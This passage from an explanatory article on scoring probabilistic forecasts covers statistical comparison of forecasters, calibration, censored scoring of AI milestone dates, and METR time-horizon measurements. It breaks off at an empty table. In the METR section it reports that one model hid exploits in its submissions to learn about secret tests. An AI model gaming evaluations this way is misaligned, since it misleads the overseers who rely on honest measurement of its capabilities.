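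The delay before the outcome is also much longer for AI milestones. Yaniv and Foster note that listeners can immediately reward a forecast for being informative, but can reward it for being accurate only after the outcome is known. This gives forecasters an incentive to be too precise, and that incentive should be stronger if the answer is decades away. Their experiments don't test this prediction, because they used questions whose answers were already known.

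## Comparing forecasters on real records

An expected score is the average over an unlimited run of events, but an evaluator has only the average over events with known outcomes. That average depends partly on luck, so the forecaster with the lower score may not be the better one. The risk of choosing the worse forecaster depends on the number of events, how much the forecasts differ and whether the outcomes are connected.

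### How many events separate two forecasters

Suppose half the events in a series have a 60% chance and half have a 40% chance. One forecaster always says 50%. Another can tell the two kinds apart and says 60% or 40%. Both are calibrated. The 50% forecaster has a Brier score of 0.25 on every event, while the informed forecaster scores 0.16 if the likelier outcome happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. The informed forecaster's advantage on a single event is therefore:

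0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09, with probability 0.6

0.25 − 0.36 = −0.11, with probability 0.4

The expected advantage is 0.6 × 0.09 − 0.4 × 0.11 = 0.01. The two possible values are 0.20 apart, so the standard deviation is 0.20 × √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.098, nearly ten times the expected advantage.

If the events are independent, the standard error of the average advantage over n events is 0.098/√n. The expected advantage equals two standard errors when:

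n = (2 × 0.098 / 0.01)² ≈ 380

Even with that many events, the observed advantage would exceed two standard errors only about half the time, because it is about as likely to fall below its expected value as above it. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 770 events. After 100 events, the forecaster who always says 50% would still be ahead about 13% of the time.

The same calculation for forecasts of 50% plus or minus d gives n = 4/d² − 16.

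| Informed forecasts | Expected Brier advantage over 50% | Events for two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | 0.0025 | 1,584 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.01 | 384 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.04 | 84 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.16 | 9 |

The last figure is rough because the normal approximation is poor for nine events. But the table shows that a short record can be enough to detect a large difference in knowledge, though usually not a small one. Changing the scoring rule has little effect. Under the logarithmic score, the 60/40 forecaster needs 389 events instead of 384.

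### The Diebold–Mariano test

With real forecasters, the evaluator doesn't know the standard deviation and has to estimate it from the record. The usual method is a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. In Ehm and colleagues' description of the test, the evaluator treats the record as a sample from a larger population and checks whether the two forecasters could have equal expected scores.

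The evaluator subtracts one forecaster's score from the other's on each event and averages the differences. The test statistic is:

average difference / √(V/n)

If the differences are independent, V is simply their variance. If they come in a time order and neighbouring ones are correlated, V also includes their covariances:

V = γ₀ + 2(w₁γ₁ + w₂γ₂ + ... + wₘγₘ)

Here γ₀ is the variance and γₖ is the covariance between differences k steps apart. Ehm and colleagues use Whitney Newey and Kenneth West's weights, wₖ = 1 − k/(m + 1), which shrink steadily as k grows. In a long record, a statistic above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

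Ignoring correlation can make a ranking look much more certain than it is. Suppose the correlation between score differences is 0.5 for neighbouring events and halves with each further step. The variance of the average is then about three times what it would be for independent events, so the 60/40 forecaster would need about 1,150 events instead of 384.

The test doesn't require calibrated forecasts, and it works with the Brier score, the CRPS or the interval score. But it compares expected scores under one scoring rule at a time, so a significant result under the Brier score doesn't establish dominance.

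### Outcomes with a common cause

Correlation can also come from a shared cause. In the earlier example of one storm over ten neighbouring towns, a forecaster who said 60% for every town would score better than one who said 50% in all ten towns if the storm hit, and worse in all ten if it missed. We therefore learn little more about the two forecasters from the ten outcomes than we would from one.

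Suppose events come in groups of m, and the correlation between the score differences of any two events in a group is r. The variance of the average difference is then 1 + (m − 1)r times as large as for independent events. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so an average over 100 events is about as precise as one over 27 independent events.

If a single cause links all the events, collecting more of them soon adds little. When the correlation between events is r, the record can't give more information than 1/r independent events would. At a correlation of 0.1 that limit is ten, so the 384 events in the earlier calculation would count as fewer than ten independent ones.

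The Diebold–Mariano test can't correct for a cause that affects the whole record equally. It estimates covariances from how the score differences vary around their average, and such a cause shifts the average itself. An evaluator would need events from other periods or fields to see how much that cause contributed to the result.

When the correlation fades with distance or time, the evaluator can resample the record in blocks. Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2024), in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, did this for thunderstorm forecasts over the tropical waters north of Australia. The record covers one summer on a grid with points about 6 km apart, so one storm system can determine the outcome at many points. They drew blocks of neighbouring places and consecutive days, recalculated the results for each resampled record, and used the variation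 to form 95% confidence intervals. Each block's length was the square root of the record's length in that dimension, which is between nine and ten days for a 90-day summer.

### Wind speed at Stateline

The wind forecasts at the Stateline wind energy centre show how a ranking can be reliable even when outcomes are dependent. The 5,136 hourly cases are far from independent. The forecasts were made two hours ahead, so consecutive ones overlapped. Gneiting and colleagues also found that the size of the standard time-series model's errors, relative to its forecast spread, stayed correlated for up to five hours.

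To deal with this, they compared average scores month by month and treated the months as independent for practical purposes. The table gives the CRPS for 2003 in metres per second.

| Month | Latest observed speed | Standard time-series model | Model with nearby stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 1.16 | 1.12 | 0.96 |
| June | 1.08 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| July | 1.29 | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| August | 1.21 | 1.11 | 0.95 |
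| September | 1.20 | 1.11 | 0.97 |
| October | 1.29 | 1.22 | 1.08 |
| November | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

If the model with nearby stations were no better than the standard model, it would have a 1 in 128 chance of winning all seven months, and the chance that either model would win all seven would be 1 in 64. This test counts only which model won each month, and the sizes of the wins make the case much stronger. The advantage was between 0.13 and 0.17 every month, and its average of 0.15 is more than 20 times the standard error estimated from the seven monthly values.

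The standard model's advantage over the latest observed speed was less regular. It ranged from 0.03 to 0.19 and averaged 0.08, about four standard errors. The ranking also depends slightly on the measure. In November the standard model had the better CRPS, but its single best guesses had a larger average error, 1.54 against 1.51 for the latest observed speed.

Gneiting and colleagues scored the forecasts as probabilities that the wind would stay below a given speed, and the model with nearby stations also had the lowest Brier score at every speed. Ehm and colleagues later compared it with a version of the standard model whose spread adapted to recent conditions. They looked at the speed that each model gave the wind a 90% chance of staying below. The wind stayed below this speed 89.7% of the time for the model with nearby stations and 90.9% for the other, so both were close to calibrated.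 The stated speeds averaged 9.2 metres per second for the model with nearby stations and 9.7 for the other. Since wind speed can't be negative, each forecast gives an interval from zero to the stated speed, and these intervals were narrower on average for the model with nearby stations. The Murphy diagrams also favoured that model.

All these results come from one site between May and November of one year. They are strong evidence about which model was better there during those months, but weaker evidence about other places or winter.

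### Estimating calibration error without choosing bins

An evaluator can also use a record to see why one forecaster did better, if the score can be split into calibration error and discrimination. The split requires multiple forecasts of the same probability, so evaluators usually group differing forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. Loveday and colleagues cite work showing that small changes to the bins can greatly change how well calibrated a forecaster appears.

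Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, let the data choose the groups by isotonic regression, which fits the best curve that never falls as the forecast rises. The "pool adjacent violators" algorithm finds this curve as follows:

1. Sort the events from the lowest forecast to the highest, and treat each event as its own group. A group's frequency is 1 if its event happened and 0 if it didn't.
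2. Look for two neighbouring groups where the one with the lower forecasts has the higher frequency. Merge them and calculate the frequency of the merged group.
3. Repeat until the frequencies never fall from one group to the next.

The final frequencies are the recalibrated forecasts. In the eight-event example below, the algorithm merges three events into one group and two into another.

| Forecast | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
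|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happened? | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recalibrated | 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The original forecasts have a Brier score of 0.200, and the recalibrated ones 0.146. Always stating the overall frequency of 50% would score 0.250. The components are differences between these scores:

calibration error = 0.200 − 0.146 = 0.054

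discrimination = 0.250 − 0.146 = 0.104

uncertainty = 0.250

The original score is exactly 0.250 − 0.104 + 0.054. The method works for any proper score for yes-or-no events. Neither calibration error nor discrimination can be negative.

The method assumes that higher forecasts go with higher chances. If a forecaster's "70%" events happened less often than the "60%" events, the method would merge the two groups and miss the difference. It also fits some chance variation, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would usually get a calibration error above zero. Eight events are too few to show that the forecaster in the example is miscalibrated. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore draw a band around the diagonal to show how far a calibrated forecaster's curve would typically stray by chance.

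### Solar flares

Dimitriadis and colleagues applied the method to forecasts of solar flares. Their main comparison covers nine sets of day-ahead forecasts on the 577 days in 2016 and 2017 for which all nine were available. Flares of at least the C1.0 class, a fairly low threshold, occurred on 30.3% of those days. The table gives the results for four of the nine sets.

| Forecast | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination | Logarithmic score |
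|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA (United States) | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.073 | 0.449 |
| SIDC (Belgium) | 0.172 | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.515 |
| ASSA (South Korea) | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.035 | infinite |
| MCSTAT (Ireland) | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.587 |

NOAA had the best result in every column. Its Murphy curve was below ASSA's at every threshold, so it dominated ASSA. Its curve was also below SIDC's at nearly every threshold.

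The choice between ASSA and MCSTAT depends on the user. MCSTAT was better at decision thresholds up to about 30%, so it suited users who could take precautions at little expense, and ASSA was better above 50%. ASSA has the better Brier score, which weights all thresholds equally, but MCSTAT has the better logarithmic score because ASSA gave a probability of zero to an outcome that occurred.

The components explain the disagreement. ASSA was well calibrated but poor at telling flare days from quiet ones. MCSTAT was better at telling them apart but gave probabilities that were too high. Recalibration would have lowered MCSTAT's Brier score to 0.159 and ASSA's to about 0.177, reversing their order. These figures are optimistic because the method recalibrates the forecasts on the same outcomes it uses to score them. Still, a user who can recalibrate the forecasts has good reason to prefer MCSTAT.

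The 0.009 gap between their Brier scores could also be luck. If the daily differences had a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error over 577 independent days would be 0.008. Active regions on the Sun can last for weeks, so the 577 days probably amount to fewer than 577 independent observations.

Rankings are even less secure for rarer events. Dimitriadis and colleagues also compared 17 sets of forecasts for flares at least ten times as strong, which occurred on 3.5% of 431 days, or about 15 days. A forecast called NICT, which only gave probabilities of 0% or 100%, had by far the best Brier score, but its logarithmic score was infinite. Under the logarithmic score, most of the 17 did worse than a constant forecast of the overall frequency.

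### How often one forecaster dominates

We can't tell from the theory how often real forecasters meet its conditions for dominance. In the 21-event example from Ehm and colleagues, dominance held for only three of the 45 pairs, but the data were artificial and imitated a survey of the public about world events, so they don't show how common dominance is among real forecasters. By the earlier formula, a forecaster would need to be able to correctly say about 83% or 17% for each of 21 independent events to be separated from the 50% forecaster by two standard errors.

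Their two economic comparisons use real records. For inflation, they compared a survey of professional forecasters with a survey of consumers over 129 quarters. The curves crossed. The professionals did better at low thresholds and the consumers at high ones, perhaps because the consumers' forecasts better matched the high inflation before 1992. But the 95% confidence bands for the difference included zero at every threshold, so the record doesn't establish an advantage for either group.

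Over 186 quarters, the professionals did better at forecasting recessions than a statistical model based on interest rates at every threshold, but the confidence bands for the difference excluded zero only at low thresholds. Each band covers only one threshold, so the chance that at least one excludes zero by luck is higher than 5%.

A forecaster who truly dominates another may often fail to do so in a finite record. The 60/40 forecaster dominates the one who always says 50% in the long run, but a finite record shows this only if at least 60% of the "60%" events happen and at most 40% of the "40%" events do. Otherwise, the 50% forecaster does better at some threshold close to 60% or 40%. Each condition holds about half the time, so if the events are independent, a record shows dominance only about a quarter of the time, however long it is. Curves that cross slightly are therefore weak evidence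 against dominance.

Having many competitors creates the opposite problem, because someone is likely to look good by luck. Dimitriadis and colleagues examined a contest in which 160 teams gave probabilities for events in the lives of 1,103 families. Even if no team were better than a benchmark, we would expect about four to beat it by two standard errors. No team beat the organisers' simple benchmarks at predicting whether the main caregiver would take part in job training. Many teams beat the benchmarks for eviction, but only slightly.

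## Applying the scores to AI milestones

The wind and solar-flare records include the outcome of every forecast, but an evaluator comparing forecasts of AI milestones will usually have to score them before some milestones have been reached. Statisticians call the date of an unreached milestone a censored outcome, because we know only that it falls after the day of scoring.

A forecast such as "30% by the end of 2028" can be scored when 2028 ends, whether or not the milestone has been reached. For distributions and intervals, the evaluator needs scores that remain proper when the milestone has not yet been reached.

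### Shortcuts that favour early dates

Scoring only the milestones that have arrived rewards forecasters for overstating their probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 30% chance by the end of 2028, and will receive a score at the end of 2028 only if the milestone has arrived. Given that it has, the chance that it arrived by the end of 2027 is 10% divided by 30%, or about 33%, and the chance that it arrived by the end of 2028 is 100%. The forecaster therefore does best by stating 33% and 100% instead of 10% and 30%.

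*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) shows the effect in a simulation of 10,000 product failures. Each lifetime is the sum of three random parts. One forecaster knows the first two parts and states the correct distribution for the third. Another also knows the first two but expects the third to be half as long as it really is. After four months, about 21% of the products have failed. If the evaluator scores only those, the forecaster who expects failures too early has the better (lower) CRPS, 0.237 compared with 0.315.

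A subtler shortcut uses the full CRPS for milestones that have arrived and adds up the penalties only to the scoring date for those that haven't. The forecast for later dates then matters only if the milestone has already arrived, in which case any cumulative probability below 100% at those dates adds to the penalty. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by putting all the remaining probability immediately after the scoring date. In the simulation, this score also favours the forecaster who expects failures too early.

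### Capping the date

Let y be the arrival date and c the scoring date. The capped date is y if the milestone has arrived by c, and c if it has not. Unlike the arrival date, the capped date is always known on the day of scoring.

A forecast of the arrival date also gives a forecast of the capped date. The probabilities for dates before c stay the same, and the remaining probability goes to c. The evaluator can then score this capped forecast against the capped date with any strictly proper score, and forecasters do best by reporting what they believe about every date before c. Taggart and colleagues prove this as a special case of a more general theorem by de Punder and colleagues. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to medical records, where patients leave a study at different times.

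### Two scores for a full distribution

The first method adds up the Brier scores for the question "has it arrived by date t?" for every t up to the scoring date. This is the CRPS with the sum stopped at the scoring date. Because the Brier score is proper for each question, the honest forecast has the lowest expected total.

The second method is a logarithmic score that uses the density f(y) if the milestone has arrived and the remaining probability if it has not. With F(c) as the stated probability of arrival by c, the penalty is:

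−log f(y), if the milestone arrived by c

−log(1 − F(c)), if it did not

We can see that this is proper by dividing the time before c into short periods of length h and treating "not yet" as one more possible outcome. The probability of arrival in the period around y is about f(y)h, so the ordinary logarithmic score for a list of outcomes is about −log f(y) − log h. The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so dropping it leaves the forecaster's incentives unchanged. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) also proves that this extension of the logarithmic score is strictly proper.

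The table compares two forecasts made at the start of 2027. In the fast forecast, the probability of arrival rises by 20 percentage points a year, and in the slow forecast by 10. The scoring date is the start of 2030.

| Outcome | Score | Fast forecast | Slow forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives at the start of 2028 | Summed Brier (years) | 0.76 | 1.29 |
| Arrives at the start of 2028 | Logarithmic | 1.61 | 2.30 |
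| Has not arrived by 2030 | Summed Brier (years) | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Has not arrived by 2030 | Logarithmic | 0.92 | 0.36 |

The logarithmic score also shows the problem with ignoring open milestones. For a milestone that has arrived, −log f(y) is the sum of −log F(c), the penalty for the forecast probability of arrival by the scoring date c, and −log(f(y)/F(c)), the penalty for the forecast of the arrival date y given arrival by c. Scoring arrivals by the second part alone gives forecasters no incentive to get the probability of arrival by c right. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) fixes this problem in general by adding a score for the total probability of a region of interest to a score for the forecast's shape inside that region.

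### The capped interval score

The third method caps both ends of the interval and the outcome at the scoring date, then applies the interval score. At 80% coverage, the penalty is again 1 for each year of width and 10 for each year the outcome falls outside the interval. In the table, the scoring date is 2029, and every year means the start of that year.

| 80% interval | After capping | Score, no arrival by 2029 | Score, arrival in mid-2027 |
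|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2040 | 2027–2029 | 2 | 2 |
| 2028–2060 | 2028–2029 | 1 | 6 |
| 2026–2028 | 2026–2028 | 12 | 2 |

If the milestone hasn't arrived, the capped outcome is 2029. The first two intervals contain it. The third misses it by a year, so its score is its width of 2 plus a penalty of 10.

Capping works here because it preserves the order of dates. Suppose a forecaster's 90% quantile is 2040. If we replace every date after 2029 with 2029, the 90% quantile of the new distribution is 2029, which is also what we get by capping 2040. The same is true of every quantile, so capping the interval a forecaster believes gives the right interval for the capped date. The ordinary interval score is proper for forecasts of that capped date.

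The evaluator needs to cap both ends of the interval as well as the outcome. If the evaluator capped only the outcome, 2027–2040 would score 13 and 2027–2029 would score 2, so forecasters would have no reason to state an end date after 2029.

Taggart and colleagues conclude that average arrival dates are not elicitable from capped outcomes. Suppose the scoring date is 2030. One forecaster gives a milestone a 90% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving in 2032, for an average of 2027.5. Another replaces 2032 with 2047, which moves the average to 2029. Capping changes both 2032 and 2047 to 2030, so the two distributions become identical and every report has the same expected penalty under both. No score can therefore make 2027.5 the unique best report for the first forecaster and 2029 for the second. This is a good reason for surveys to ask for quantiles, such as the median,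 which is 2027 for both forecasters.

The cap also applies to milestones that arrived before the scoring date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), three groups gave a year by which an AI model had a 50% chance of succeeding 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records), 2030 among AI experts and 2037 among the public. Suppose a model reaches this milestone at the end of 2027 and we score the groups at the end of 2029. The quantile loss for a median is half the error, so the capped penalties are 0.5 for the superforecasters and 1 for each of the other groups.

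Using full penalties for early arrivals and capped ones for the rest is the second shortcut again, and it favours forecasters who expect milestones early. Without the cap, the public's penalty would be 5 and the experts' 1.5, which looks fairer because the date is known and the public was further off. But if the milestone had not been reached by the end of 2029, both would score zero, however close to 2037 the real date was.

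An evaluator who collects published intervals may not know their coverage. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* had to guess or extrapolate 80% intervals because researchers had stated their ranges in different ways. If the milestone is still open in 2029, the interval 2026–2028 scores 6 if treated as a 50% interval, 12 as an 80% interval and 22 as a 90% interval, so the ranking of forecasts could depend on the coverage the evaluator guessed.

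### What the scoring date leaves untested

The forecasters' claims about dates after 2029 have not affected these scores. The interval 2028–2060 would have had the same score if it had ended in 2030 or 2500. It scored better than 2027–2040 only because it started a year later. An interval of 2035–2060 would score zero if the milestone hadn't arrived, although its forecaster may be badly wrong about the 2030s.

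No other formula can fill this gap. Jonkers and colleagues point out that two forecasts that agree up to the end of the record imply the same observable outcomes, so no score based on those outcomes can be strictly proper for differences after that point. In their example, a study that follows patients for two years can't test a five-year forecast without extrapolation.

Evidence about upper quantiles accumulates especially slowly. In Taggart and colleagues' simulation, two forecasters with different knowledge each stated a date by which a product had a 90% chance of failing. With scoring at six months, both dates were later than the scoring date in about 97% of cases. The difference between the forecasters' scores was significant over 500,000 cases but not over 10,000. The same would happen with AI forecasts scored after a year or two, since most 90% quantiles would still be in the future.

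The ranking of imperfect forecasters can change with the scoring date. One forecaster in the simulation knew two of the three parts of each lifetime but overestimated the third by a factor of three. Another knew only one part and stated the correct distribution for the rest. The first had the better summed Brier score at six months (0.380 against 0.440), but the second had the better score at twelve months (0.920 against 0.943). Plotting the average Brier score against the date t shows where the ranking changes, here between six and seven months. The early part of the curve matters more to a user who has to decide soon.

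Real forecasts can be compared even when most of the predicted events have not happened by the end of the forecast period. Taggart and colleagues scored two Australian systems that predict when a river will first exceed a flood level, up to seven days ahead. For more than 81% of the 665 issue times, the river stayed below the minor flood level for all seven days. One system still had a significantly better summed Brier score, at 3.29 hours against 3.74 (p = 0.03). It also had a better capped interval score for the middle 50% intervals, but that difference was not significant.

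These examples use a scoring date fixed in advance. If questions close at different times, the evaluator must assume that the closing time is independent of how near the milestone was, given the other known facts. An AI benchmark could easily violate this assumption. Its developers may retire it because models have nearly mastered it, so the questions that close early would be the ones closest to a "yes".

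Jonkers and colleagues handle varying closing times by averaging the capped score over the times at which the record might have ended. The probabilities of those times must come from a source other than the forecasts being scored. In one of their simulated settings, several scores that took their weights from the forecasts ranked the true forecast last of five.

### The chance of "never"

Some milestones may never arrive, and the uncapped CRPS doesn't work with an infinite date. Capping solves this without a special rule, because it replaces both "never" and "in 2045" with the scoring date. The remaining probability, 1 − F(c), includes the chance that the milestone never arrives. An interval can also end in "never". Someone who gives a milestone a 30% chance of never arriving has "never" as their 90% quantile. When scored on any date before 2060, the interval "2028 to never" gets the same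 score as "2028 to 2060".

As a result, two forecasters who agree about every date up to 2029 get the same score in 2029, even if one puts the chance of "never" at 5% and the other at 60%. Waiting longer tests these probabilities only indirectly. The second forecaster can't give the milestone more than a 40% chance of arriving by any date, so if it does arrive, this forecaster's penalty under the summed Brier score grows the longer the evaluator keeps counting. No scoring date can confirm "never". A survey can replace "never" with "not by" a last date, such as 2100.

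### Forecasts that depend on a condition

In its survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked separately whether and when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It first asked for the probability that, before 2100, most members of its panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. It then asked when this would happen, assuming it did. The median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

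The 2050 figure is conditional, so it is not the date by which AGI is as likely as not. We multiply the conditional probability by 80% to get the unconditional one. The last column gives the logarithmic penalty for a single forecaster with these probabilities if AGI has not been recognised by the end of the year shown.

| Year | Chance, given AGI before 2100 | Unconditional chance | Penalty if no AGI by then |
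|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% | 0.22 |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% | 0.51 |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% | 0.92 |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% | 1.61 |

The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, around 2057 if the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. The superforecasters' median probability was also 80%, and their conditional median was slightly earlier, at 2047.

Multiplying the medians gives only rough figures for the panel, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different experts. Each of these imaginary panels of three has a median of 80% for AGI before 2100 and a median of 50% for AGI by 2050 if it arrives before 2100.

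| | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 90% × 90% = 81% | 90% × 50% = 45% |
| Member 2 | 80% × 30% = 24% | 80% × 70% = 56% |
| Member 3 | 40% × 50% = 20% | 50% × 30% = 15% |
| Median of the products | 24% | 45% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40% for both panels. It is better to multiply each person's answers first and then take the median, but this requires the individual responses and usually some judgement. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes two steps for a different survey, in which AI researchers gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The analyst fits a distribution to each person's answers and then combines the distributions, making choices in both steps that the answers don't determine.

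Multiplying each forecaster's two answers is also the way to score conditional forecasts before 2100. This gives an ordinary distribution, with the remaining 20% on "not before 2100", that any of the three capped scores can use. If an evaluator in 2040 instead scored the conditional dates only if AGI had already arrived, forecasters would again gain by stating dates that are too early.

If AGI arrives in year y, the logarithmic penalty is the sum of −log p and −log g(y), where p is the forecast chance of AGI before 2100 and g is the conditional density of its arrival year. If AGI hasn't arrived, the penalty doesn't separate into chance and timing. For example, a forecaster who says "80%, and half of that by 2050" gives AGI the same 40% chance by 2050 as one who says "40%, and certainly by 2050 if at all". Both receive a penalty of 0.51 if 2050 ends without AGI, even though the first then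 still gives AGI a two-in-three chance before 2100 and the second has ruled it out.

The answer will also depend on how the panel understands AGI. A footnote in the institute's report describes it as a system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That differs from the 90th-percentile standard and doesn't mention cost. The panel might also take a few years to agree that a system qualifies, so a forecaster who is right about when the system appears could still score poorly on the date of recognition.

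### Outcomes that nobody can measure precisely

Even a numerical milestone can have an uncertain outcome, as with the time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR estimates this length by fitting a curve to the model's results on more than a hundred software tasks.

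The curve is hard to place once a model can do most of the longest tasks. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks.

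Suppose the milestone was a 50% time horizon of 16 hours by the middle of 2026. Mythos Preview reached it if the published estimate is used, but not if the lower end of the 95% interval has to be above 16 hours. A forecaster who had said 30% would have a Brier score of 0.49 under the first rule and 0.09 under the second. The scores would be reversed for a forecaster who had said 70%.

The estimated time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how cheating was counted. In its June 2026 evaluation, METR (2026) found that the model, for example, hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a secret set of tests. The 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours) if cheating attempts counted as failures, which is METR's standard method. It was 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400 hours) if they were discarded, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR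 did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

The choice of scale can reverse a ranking by the interval score. Suppose a low forecaster gave an 80% interval of 4–10 hours for this model and a high forecaster gave 10–40 hours. The table shows their scores in hours and in doublings (the base-2 logarithm of hours). In the last row, the outcome is assumed to be exactly 270 hours.

| Cheating attempts count as | Outcome (hours) | Low, in hours | High, in hours | Low, in doublings | High, in doublings |
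|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 | 19 | 30 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Discarded | 71 | 616 | 340 | 29.6 | 10.3 |
| Successes | 270 | 2,606 | 2,330 | 48.9 | 29.5 |

In hours, the low forecaster does better if cheating counts as failure, and the high forecaster does better under either alternative.

One remedy is to cap the horizon at 16 hours, the limit of reliable measurement. The high forecaster's interval becomes 10–16 hours and scores 6 under all three rules. The low forecaster scores 19 if cheating counts as failure and 66 otherwise, so the ranking no longer depends on the rule. However, the capped score can't be used to compare forecasts above 16 hours. The cap also can't correct a wrong estimate when the real horizon is below 16 hours. For Mythos Preview, an estimate of "at least 16 hours" gives the low forecaster 66 and the high one 6. If the real horizon was 9 hours, which is inside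 METR's interval, the low forecaster should have scored 6 and the high one 16.

Another remedy is to average the penalty over the possible outcomes. For a yes-or-no milestone, let w be the evaluator's probability that it has arrived. Because the Brier score is proper, a forecaster does best by predicting what w will be on average. If the evaluator is calibrated, this average is also the probability that the milestone has arrived. If the evaluator tends to doubt real successes, the score rewards forecasts that are too low. Like the closing times of questions, w has to come from evidence other than the forecasts.

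Averaging works less well when one possible outcome is very large. Suppose an evaluator thinks that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was either 11.3 or 71 hours. If the forecasts are scored in hours, the high forecaster has the better average score whenever the chance of 71 hours is above about 4%, because the low forecaster's large miss at 71 hours dominates the average.

A forecaster also needs to know whether the question is about the real horizon or the published estimate. METR's interval for Mythos Preview corresponds roughly to a standard error of 0.7 doublings. If a forecaster's uncertainty about the real horizon has a standard deviation of 1 doubling, the standard deviation for the estimate is √(1² + 0.7²), or about 1.2. An 80% interval that allows only for uncertainty about the real horizon would contain about 71% of the published estimates. A forecaster who was perfectly calibrated about the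 real horizon would therefore look overconfident when scored against the published estimates.

The measure used to resolve a forecast can change before the outcome is known. METR corrected a statistical mistake in its estimates in March 2026. In November it released an updated plot that adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". A question about "METR's time horizon" should therefore specify the version of the tasks, the treatment of cheating and the date on which the evaluator will take the estimate. If an old question does not specify these details, the evaluator can score the forecasts under each plausible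 reading and report whether their ranking stays the same.

### Hours or doublings

The first row of the table contains a second reversal. When the outcome is 11.3 hours, the low forecaster wins with a score of 19 against 30 if the evaluator scores in hours, but the high forecaster wins with 2.0 against 3.1 if the evaluator scores in doublings. The high interval is five times as wide as the low one in hours, but only about one and a half times as wide in doublings.

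Both versions are proper, and an honest forecaster would give the same interval for either, since an equal-tailed interval stays equal-tailed after a change of scale. But the scale determines how much each error counts, so changing it can reverse the ranking of two forecasters with different strengths.

When horizons are scored in hours, the models with the longest horizons dominate the average score. Suppose one forecaster's upper end is 30 minutes for a model whose horizon turns out to be an hour, and another's is 14.5 hours for a model whose horizon turns out to be 16 hours. The first was wrong by a factor of two and the second by about 10%. At 80% coverage, the penalties for these misses are 5 and 15 when measured in hours, but 10 and 1.4 when measured in doublings.

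For most purposes, doublings are a better unit than hours for scoring forecasts of time horizons. METR averages human completion times geometrically and, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, fits its curve to the logarithm of task length, so the uncertainty in its estimates is closer to a percentage than to a fixed number of hours. Doublings also convert easily to calendar time. Newsroom America reports that horizons doubled every four months in METR's original plot. On that trend, missing by one doubling amounts to being four months early or late, whether the horizon is one hour or sixteen.

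Hours could still be the right scale for a user whose gains or losses grow in proportion to task length, such as a company that pays for each hour of human work it can't hand over to a model. Calendar years remain the natural scale for arrival dates. The evaluator should choose the scale before the outcomes are known, to avoid picking one that favours a particular forecaster.

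## How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Several public sets of AI forecasts now have known outcomes, but few organisers published enough detail to score them fully. Some gave only the group's median answer, which can be compared with the result but can't show whether the forecasters were calibrated, and which provides no interval to score. Others reported interval coverage without interval widths, or a few quantiles for one or two questions.

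### The AI Digest survey for 2025

In late 2024 AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people to forecast where several measures of AI progress would stand on 31 December 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people responded between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. All the questions were optional.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the answers a year later. Most respondents had found the survey through X or AI Digest's newsletter. About three-quarters said they had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

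Respondents gave a median for each quantity and could add an 80% interval. The table shows the group's median (the median of those medians) and the share of intervals that contained the result. The first five rows are benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems.

| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result | Coverage of 80% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
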